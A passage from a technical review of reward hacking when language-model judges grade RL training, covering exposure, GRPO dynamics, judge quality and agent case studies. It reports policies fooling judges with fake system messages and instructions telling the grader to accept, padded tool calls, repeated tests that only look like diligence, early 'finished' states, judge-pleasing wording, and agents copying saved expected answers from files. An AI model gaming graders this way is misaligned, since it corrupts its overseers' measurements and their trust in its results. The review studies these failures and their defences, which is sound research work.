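LiteGUI's plan score doesn't meet the conditions either. The judge grades the plan's text, which the policy can improve without making any progress on the screen. The trainer also uses the score itself as the reward, rather than the change in score from one state to the next. It couldn't calculate that change, because training never executes the action and so there is no next state to score.

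Shaping also has no effect if GRPO compares only the total discounted rewards of whole attempts. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so correct shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit to each step separately.

Even when potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, it may not speed up learning, and a bad potential can slow it down. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their small training experiment because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the experiment provides no evidence that shaping speeds up learning.

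### Grading a plan by the action it produces

A trainer can also test a plan by what another model does with it, instead of asking a judge whether it looks good. In *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) split a phone agent into three models. A coordinator writes the next instruction, an executor turns it into an action, and a state tracker keeps a written summary of progress. They freeze the executor's weights and train the coordinator first, then the state tracker.

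The reward is

R = α₁ × format + α₂ × executor's action,

where α₁ and α₂ are weights and a fixed rule scores the executor's action. An instruction that sounds sensible but leads to the wrong tap therefore earns little.

The same method could catch plan D in the folder example. That plan wrongly marks "create a new folder" as done, so its next step is to type the name. An executor that followed it would type "Reports" with no new folder selected, and the action check would mark that action as wrong, even if a judge reading the plan would have missed the false tick.

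Deng and colleagues compared three systems on phone-control benchmarks. All three systems used GUI-R1-7B to carry out actions. The figures are success rates in percent.

| System | AITZ | AMEX | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B alone | 30.59 | 43.69 | 38.79 |
| With GPT-5 | 40.55 | 35.80 | 42.47 |
| With the trained coordinator and state tracker | 43.05 | 48.48 | 53.69 |

The trained models helped on all three benchmarks and outperformed GPT-5, a much stronger general-purpose model. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the trained system also differs from GUI-R1-7B alone in its structure and its initial training on demonstrations. None of the comparisons includes a coordinator trained on a judge's scores, so they can't show that execution feedback is better than a judge.

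The executor also introduces errors into the reward. A good instruction earns a low reward if the executor misses the button, and a vague one earns a high reward if the executor guesses the right action from the screen. The coordinator may also learn phrasing that suits one executor, although Deng and colleagues report that their trained models improved several different ones. The rule still scores one action at a time, so a plan can earn the full reward for its next step even if its later steps would fail.

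## How training finds the judge's errors and how far it exploits them

A judge may accept many kinds of bad output, but training can reinforce only the kinds that the policy produces. If LiteGUI's judge gave full marks to any plan written in Latin, this would do no harm, because the policy doesn't write such plans. But the policy already writes a plan with a false tick now and then. When the judge accepts one and its reward is above its group's average, training makes the policy write more like it, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake.

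The experiments in this section trained language models on single questions, mostly in mathematics, rather than on agent tasks. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Mathematics is convenient because a program can check each answer and so identify the wrong answers that the judge rewarded. LiteGUI's judge also grades one output at a time, so training should exploit its errors through the same loop, but the speed and extent could be quite different.

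### Exposure

A policy's *propensity* for a flaw is the share of its outputs that contain the flaw. The *exposure* is the share of its outputs that contain the flaw and earn a reward anyway, which equals the propensity multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw.

In the earlier example, the judge accepted 4% of obviously bad plans and 90% of those with convincing false ticks. If 18% of all plans are obviously bad and 2% contain false ticks, the exposures are 0.18 × 0.04 = 0.72% and 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. Plans with false ticks are one-ninth as common as obviously bad plans, but they receive two and a half times as many rewards.

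In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and the only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They used 14 families of worthless answers, taken from earlier work, that can fool such judges. Some consist of punctuation or random characters, some only assert that the answer is correct, and others imitate a system message or tell the grader to accept. One judge accepted an unsupported claim of correctness on 90% of problems, even though its prompt contained the correct answer.

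The policy almost never wrote answers from these families on its own (19 of 174,760 samples), so Lyu and colleagues planted them before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with answers from each family, about a quarter of the data in total. They varied each family's percentage across three starting policies, so that a family that was rare in one was common in another, while the judge's rating of it stayed the same.

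They then did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted patterns. For each pattern, they tracked the share of test outputs that were wrong and showed the pattern but were still accepted by the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2.

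Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of training steps before exploitation began, as one would expect if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. In these runs, it took between 234 and 804 rewards.

Planting patterns in a quarter of the data is a large intervention, so Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two patterns each, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that ranking the two patterns by exposure would give a different order from ranking them by one of its two factors. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge. Each training step used 256 outputs, so the last column is 256 times the exposure.

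| Run | Planted pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Appeal to authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| First | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| Second | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Second | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in all six runs. In the first run, this was the appeal to authority, although the judge accepted the other pattern more often. In the second, the policy exploited the unsupported claim first, although it had been writing more imitation system messages.

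A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a much poorer guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned verifier, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

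Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. Once that pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts it. If that rate is 61%, a second pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time will usually beat the average and start to spread, provided the policy still produces it. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The judge's false-positive rate therefore matters more as training goes on.

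In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected the pattern that the policy had previously exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

The evidence for exposure is limited. All 12 exploited runs began from three starting policies, all versions of one small model. The false-positive rate alone also predicted almost as well whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four core judges, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 93.7% of the time. But the planting had made every pattern reasonably common. Natural flaws probably vary much more in frequency, so ignoring propensity would be a bigger mistake with an ordinary policy.

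A trainer could apply the method to LiteGUI by sampling plans after distillation, counting how often each known flaw appears and measuring how often the judge accepts plans that contain it. The method can only test for flaws that someone has already thought of.

### Why hard problems make exploitation easier

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The reason lies in how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction q of the outputs in a group of 8, giving each accepted output a reward of 1 and each rejected output 0. The mean reward is q and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so an accepted output has the advantage

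(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The table gives the advantages for different numbers of accepted outputs.

| Outputs accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted output | Advantage of a rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only accepted output in its group. It then gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with −0.35 if the judge rejected it. On an easy problem with six accepted answers, the same trick gets an advantage of 0.54 when it works and −1.62 when it fails.

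On average, training reinforces a flaw only if the judge accepts outputs with that flaw more often than the policy's other outputs. If the flaw has a false-positive rate f and the judge accepts a share q of the policy's outputs, the flaw's average advantage is roughly (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). At the start of training, the three judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A flaw that they accept half the time would have an average advantage of about +0.7 on the hard problems and −0.3 on the easy ones, so it would spread on the hard problems and die out on the easy ones.

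Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted answers on both sets, so they weren't simply more lenient on hard problems. However, the two sets came partly from different sources, which might explain some of the difference.

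GRPO's division by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Without that division, an accepted answer would still have scored about 0.8 above its group's average on hard problems and less than 0.4 above the average on easy ones.

LiteGUI's graded rewards don't fit this formula, but they can produce the same effect. If the judge overrates one plan by wrongly ticking it, and the other plans' rewards are tied, that plan gets a large advantage. This is most likely on screens where the policy produces no good plans.

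### How far exploitation goes

Answers made of punctuation are easy to spot once someone reads them, but policies can also learn to write wrong solutions that look ordinary. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, October 2026) reports this result from experiments with nothing planted. The experiments covered 12 pairings of a policy and a judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each judge read the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the final answer was right.

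In one accepted solution, the policy correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen2.5 judge scored this solution 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that the answer checker had marked wrong, the first error was most often a wrong approach to the problem (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28).

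Haosen Wang recorded how often the judge accepted held-out answers in 11 of 12 pairings, and acceptance rose after training in all 11. But the policy's accuracy, averaged over repeat runs, never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level in any of the 12. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead (a *gold* reward), the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it might not have improved much in this time with any reward.

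The next table compares the weakest and strongest Qwen2.5 judges. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the false-positive rates, Haosen Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, start | Policy accuracy, step 150 |
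|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

With the weak judge, nearly every wrong answer eventually passed, and both policies became much worse at mathematics. The strong judge prevented that decline but produced no lasting gain, and its false-positive rate still more than doubled. The 54% figure is somewhat too high because the program that extracted final answers misread some correct ones. In a sample of 50 answers marked wrong from that pairing, 12 were right.

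LiteGUI's judge has a false-positive rate of 12.6% on its calibration set, close to the 16% in the third row, which nearly tripled within 150 steps. LiteGUI's learning rate is a twelfth of Haosen Wang's, which should slow any such rise. But LiteGUI trains on about 1.1 million outputs, compared with fewer than 10,000 in 150 of Wang's steps.

Accuracy on the outputs sampled for training did improve, which could easily have misled a trainer. With the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge, it rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. These outputs are sampled randomly because training needs variety within each group. Training made the policy produce its most likely answer more consistently, which raised average accuracy without measurably improving that answer. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 14.7 points for random samples but by only 2.6 points for the policy's most likely answers, too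 little to distinguish from no change. A trainer could probably get much of the same benefit by lowering the sampling temperature.

A judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) came close to this limit by training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model had to give short answers without reasoning, which kept its accuracy on GSM8K at about 20%. The share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, which was about 74 points above its accuracy, out of a possible 79. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap later reached only 9 points.

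Policies that usually fail therefore have the most room to exploit the judge's errors. After training, LiteGUI's 2B policy still fails about 87% of OSWorld tasks, so a judge of whole attempts could in principle overrate its success rate by about 87 percentage points. This upper limit doesn't predict how far a policy will actually exploit the judge.

### Is it the judge or the gap?

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Some think the judge's own quality matters most, while others point to a *capability gap*, where the policy is more capable than the judge. If the gap is what matters, a frozen judge becomes less safe as training succeeds, because the policy improves and the judge doesn't. LiteGUI's 30B policy, for example, ends up slightly ahead of its judge on Lite-Bench.

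Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and debate training adds a second model that argues against each answer. For comparison, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model without debate on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

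The policy's accuracy reached about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary written as if by the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner.

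That result fits the gap account and the other account equally well, because weakening the judge lowers its quality and also puts it further behind the policy. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to pair judges and policies so that the better judge has the smaller lead over its policy.

Haosen Wang chose two such comparisons before running them. Wang measured the judge's lead as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The lead is 2.40 with the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, but only 1.49 with the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, because the larger policy is much better at solving the problems. The gap account predicts that the 3B judge should take at least as long to be exploited. Instead, its false-positive rate rose halfway from its initial value to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, or 3.5 times sooner. In the second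 comparison, the judge with the larger lead also reached its halfway point sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

Across all 12 pairings, final exploitation tended to be shallower for judges with higher AUCs. The rank correlation between AUC and final depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead and final depth was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. These 12 pairings can't establish that the judge's quality matters and its lead doesn't, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. That interval is also probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies and so aren't independent.

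A deeper problem is that there were only two policies. The lead is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus one constant for the smaller policy and another for the larger. The two explanations can therefore differ only in how they account for the contrast between these policies. A convincing test would need many more policies with a wide range of abilities.

The pairings also barely cover the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. In 11 of the 12, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from a different model family, which solved the problems about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it graded. None of Haosen Wang's judges could reason before giving a verdict, whereas the standard Gemini judge could. That may be one reason why the Gemini policy improved before it declined,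 while Wang's policies showed no clear improvement.

Size alone is a poor measure of a judge's quality. In Haosen Wang's experiments, larger judges were more robust within each model family, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters differed greatly between families. The false-positive rate rose by 37% of the gap between its starting value and 100% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

A larger judge can also share a smaller one's weaknesses. Zhou took the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write while acting as its own judge, and gave them to judges that had played no part in the training. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those learned during it. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose from 76% to 92%. Haosen Wang found less transfer. Errors learned against the weakest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, though errors learned against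 the stronger ones fooled it to some extent. A policy may have to find more generally convincing mistakes to get past a stronger judge.

### Why rising rewards can hide falling quality

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models mathematically how reward and correctness diverge in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a fixed verifier accepts or rejects each output. In the model, the verifier accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones, called hacks. If a is the share of outputs the verifier accepts, and h is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, then the share of outputs that are correct is a(1 − h).

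Training raises a, the average reward, but the reward does not depend on h, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while h rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward increases by 60%, but the share of correct outputs falls from 40% to 32%. Correctness falls whenever a times the rate of increase of h exceeds (1 − h) times the rate of increase of a.

To find out when h grows, Moya and colleagues compare how an update affects correct outputs (G), hacks (H) and rejected outputs (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

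(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term, called *hack bias*, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so training reinforces them more as they become more common.

The first term, *leakage*, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that make correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also make hacks more likely than correct ones. Suppose good plans differ from rejected ones mainly in having clear, confident checklists. If plans with false ticks have even clearer, more confident ones, an update that teaches this style will help those plans most. If good plans instead differ mainly in describing the screen accurately, leakage could be negative and reduce the share of hacks.

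The share of accepted outputs that are hacks at the start of training can determine whether correctness improves. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A trainer who looked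 only at the reward would have seen a nearly perfect run, though such an extreme result depends partly on how many hacks were in the mixture.

However detailed the training record is, it can't reveal whether some accepted outputs are hacks. Consider two cases with the same verifier, prompts and starting policy, where every accepted output is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The verdicts are the same in both, so the updates and all later outputs have the same probabilities, and an alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in both. Moya and colleagues also prove that no such record can guarantee a correction that reduces hacks without losing correct outputs, and they propose auditing accepted outputs instead.

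A trainer still has options despite the proof, because people usually know something about the task that the record doesn't contain. For example, someone who reads a plan with "create a new folder" ticked off can look at the screenshot and see that there is no folder. Unlike more judge scores, that check supplies new information about correctness.

### Errors that repeat across questions

Exposure counts the rewards from each of the judge's errors separately. But the model being trained uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward on one question changes its answers to others. The effect of an error therefore also depends on how wide a range of questions it can be exploited on.

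Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a transformer that multiplied single digits and had about 100,000 parameters. The task had 64 problems and 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each problem to the same one for all 64, while the number of errors in the verifier stayed the same.

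Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer, and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, the wrong share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

The mechanism resembles the effect of a group's average reward. When the judge accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training raises that answer's probability on other problems too, and when the judge rejects it, training lowers the probability. Updates from the other 63 problems therefore counteract an error that works on only one problem, but not an error that works on all of them. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that the problems no longer shared parameters, the difference disappeared.

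The results also depended on the learning rate. At the rate used for these figures, the shared error ended at very different levels across runs, and its average rise from 12.8% to 16.0% was within the margin of error. At three times that rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At still higher rates, even the isolated errors grew.

This affects which of a verifier's mistakes are worth fixing first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. The first left the model 8 points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at another. For LiteGUI, this suggests that a general tendency to accept false ticks would be more serious than an equal number of unrelated mistakes about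 particular icons, although this extrapolates from a tiny model with two-digit answers.

Experiments with real judges and larger policies suggest something similar. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question. On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

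The judge's errors about a whole category carried over to new questions much more strongly. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A judge with a strict threshold rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model was asked about other former-state capitals that it had previously known, and it answered "I don't know" 98% of the time. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

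To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as an answer key would, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused to name 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. The model trained with the strict judge still knew most of the capitals it refused to name. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

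These errors were rejections of good answers, whereas those in the multiplication experiment were false positives. But preferences about the form of an answer, which can reward bad work, also carried over to new questions. In all eight runs, a grader that favoured long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer. A false tick is more like such a preference than a single wrong fact, because a policy can add one to a plan in any program. If LiteGUI's judge tends to accept false ticks, the policy could plausibly learn to add them from training on a few hundred screens, and then do the same in programs it has never seen.

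## What agents do when they satisfy the grader and not the task

Agents can mislead a grader in more ways than a model that answers mathematics problems can. They call tools, edit files or move objects, and the grader can misread the result of any of these actions. Developers have described such cases in phone apps, programming, web research, robotics and contract review. Their evidence ranges from measured training runs to brief accounts of a problem and its fix.

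### Material that confuses the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. One task is to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. The verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with the actions that human annotators listed in advance. Code checks the order, the timing and fixed values such as ID numbers. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, grades free text, such as the body of a message, because many different wordings can be correct.

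The verifier agreed with people on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. A judge that relied entirely on a language model agreed with people on 72%, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successes. Since the judge accepted 83% of the successes, it must also have accepted about a third of the failures.

In training runs, agents still got past the verifier by filling their tool calls with material that led the language model to accept actions it should have rejected. This worked until Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the text. Agents presumably could not get past the exact checks this way, because extra material does not make a wrong ID number match.

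*MEMENTO* (2026) reports that an agent that takes notes while working through very long texts frequently hacked its judge in early training. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared the agent's final answers with the correct ones. The fix suggests that the agent had been hedging, giving ambiguous or overly long answers, and inserting special tokens. Simple rules and a separate call to a language model now screen each answer for these problems. An answer that fails the screen loses every reward, including those for good notes and well-calibrated confidence.

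*MEMENTO* uses a different judge, Qwen3-235B, for its final evaluation, so that tricks learned against the training judge don't inflate the reported accuracy. But both judges belong to the same model family, and Zhou's results suggest that the larger one may share some of the training judge's weaknesses.

### Behaviour that only looks like diligence

Some judges grade how an agent works as well as what it produces, but an agent can perform the expected steps without doing the work they are meant to accomplish. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train programming agents of 9 and 27 billion parameters that first plan a task in stages, such as repairing a bug and then testing the repair. Code checks each stage's completion conditions where it can, and a language model judges the rest.

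One such condition requires the agent to keep fixing and retrying. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to mislead the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything. Because agents already rerun tests for good reasons, this behaviour could have high exposure even if it doesn't often mislead the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exposure was the measure that best predicted the first exploit.

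Their defence is a set of small programs that penalise any step showing consecutive repetition, a command that does nothing or a similar pattern. The programs never give a bonus, so the policy can't collect extra reward by satisfying them.

The trainer combines the penalty with two rewards. Every step earns 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The trainer then adds a stage reward (0.5 in successful attempts, 0.2 in failed ones) if the agent completes the stage and subtracts it otherwise. A penalised step can earn at most −1. The table shows the resulting rewards.

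| Attempt | Stage accepted as complete? | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Yes | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Succeeds | No | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fails | Yes | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Fails | No | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In a successful attempt, pointless repetition lowers the repeated step's reward from 1.5 to −1. In a failed attempt, however, it can increase the reward. If the repeated tests lead the judge to accept the stage, those steps earn −1 and the others earn −0.8. If the judge rejects the stage, every step earns −1.2.

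This matters most when all attempts at a task fail, because only the stage rewards and penalties then distinguish one attempt from another. Wang and colleagues apply them when a group's success rate is zero or at least 75%, and otherwise use only the final outcome. They say the checks prevent most of the common tricks, but the formula leaves some incentive to try them on the hardest tasks.

An agent can also make tool calls and ignore what comes back. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. They study research agents that search the web, local documents and other sources, and whose reward is usually

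R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer came from the search results. An agent that already knows the answer can make a well-formed search, disregard the results and earn full marks. Here the judge needn't make any mistake, because the answer really is correct. The trouble comes when the agent's memory is wrong and its searches give the user false confidence.

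Ma and colleagues describe two symptoms. The agent may settle on one tool for everything, or its reasoning may stay the same when someone changes the meaning of the retrieved text. To detect the first, they measure how evenly an agent spreads its calls over K tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. Equal use of all the tools gives 1, and using only one gives 0. For DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained on the live web, this number fell during training. A fall is only a warning sign, since one tool may simply be the best for most questions. Changing the retrieved text is a better test of whether the agent uses it.

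Their remedy builds that test into the reward. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results helped and cite the passages it used. It gets credit for a citation only if the passage exists and the citation is consistent with its verdict. An agent could meet those rules by citing passages at random, so the trainer also degrades the cited evidence and measures how far the agent's probability of answering "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns the agent 0.6, and no change earns it nothing. Another reward compares the final answer with the retrieved evidence.

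Rule-based rewards can encourage useless activity as easily as judges can. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter chemistry agent trained with a reward that counted how many of the necessary tool calls it made but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The agent made 98% of the necessary calls by calling almost every tool. It averaged 18.33 calls per question, when about three would have been enough, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of attempts, it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

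After the researchers added a term for precision (the share of calls that were necessary), the agent's average number of calls returned to within 0.1 of the correct number, and the agent always finished. They had deliberately skipped the usual training on demonstrations, which might have delayed the problem by teaching the agent good habits first.

### States that look finished

For robots, a judge often must decide from video whether the task is done. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, an assembly task, with a multimodal model's verdicts as the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero in five runs with different random seeds. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the part. The policy learned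 to reach such states, and the reward gave it no incentive to go further.

This is the clearest of the robot and computer-use cases because the simulator provided the true state at every moment, so the researchers could plot that state against the judge's score. The policy never completed the assembly, so every positive reward it received was a false positive.

Gumbsch and colleagues fix the judge before training begins. They take between three and ten successful demonstrations and cut each one into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different moments. People have labelled the moments when the task is complete. A second model reads some of the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new task instruction for the judge, and the researchers keep it if it scores better on

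(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The tiny weight reflects how much more Gumbsch and colleagues fear false positives than false negatives. But it also means that an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a maximum of 1.01, the same as one that makes it accept every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones. Once the search finds the reject-everything instruction, it rarely moves on to a better one, so they repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

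The improved instructions led to better policies than other judge-based rewards did on a range of simulated tasks, and they also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. But the unfinished clips all come from attempts that were going well, so they don't test how the judge would score states that no demonstration contains. A policy in training can reach such states, for example by leaving a part balanced beside its target.

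Newer judges still give failed attempts credit for looking finished, but how often they do so varies widely. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) examined 33 attempts in which the robot completed none of the task, and counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median for fully successful attempts at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored five attempts (15%) that high. LRM-8B, a reward model built for robots, did so for 25 (76%). Several other specialised models reached 58%, so specialised training did not guarantee a stricter judge. These attempts were existing recordings, and a policy trained against even the best of these judges might find more of the states that earned undeserved credit.

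### Wording the judge prefers

An agent can earn a higher grade by describing the same work differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran agents that review contracts, flag clauses that break company policy and explain what is wrong. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. An automatic optimiser, also a language model, rewrote the agent's prompt and kept the changes that raised the score, without altering the model's weights.

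The optimiser's new prompt told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying bad clauses did not improve. The size of the increase is a little uncertain, because the suites that graded explanations this way had at most 19 cases each, and no single set that small can produce both percentages. The figures must either pool several suites or cover different cases before and after.

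Wahi requires a change to the prompt to pass fixed mechanical checks, such as a limit on new examples, before a language model reviews it. The model can't overrule a rejection by these checks. Wahi also holds back some cases to detect overfitting. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones.

That result is good evidence against memorisation, but it wouldn't expose an agent that had learned to raise the judge's scores without doing better work. The same kind of judge grades both sets of cases, so wording that raises one score would also raise the other. To catch this, someone would have to measure the quality of the work separately, as Wahi did with the agent's precision.

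In other runs, the agents had access to files, found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one contract suite, while the same agent with no tools and no saved files passed 68.1%. The copying was exposed when the agents passed a faulty case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now removes the files and puts an impossible case in each suite, so a perfect score raises an alarm.

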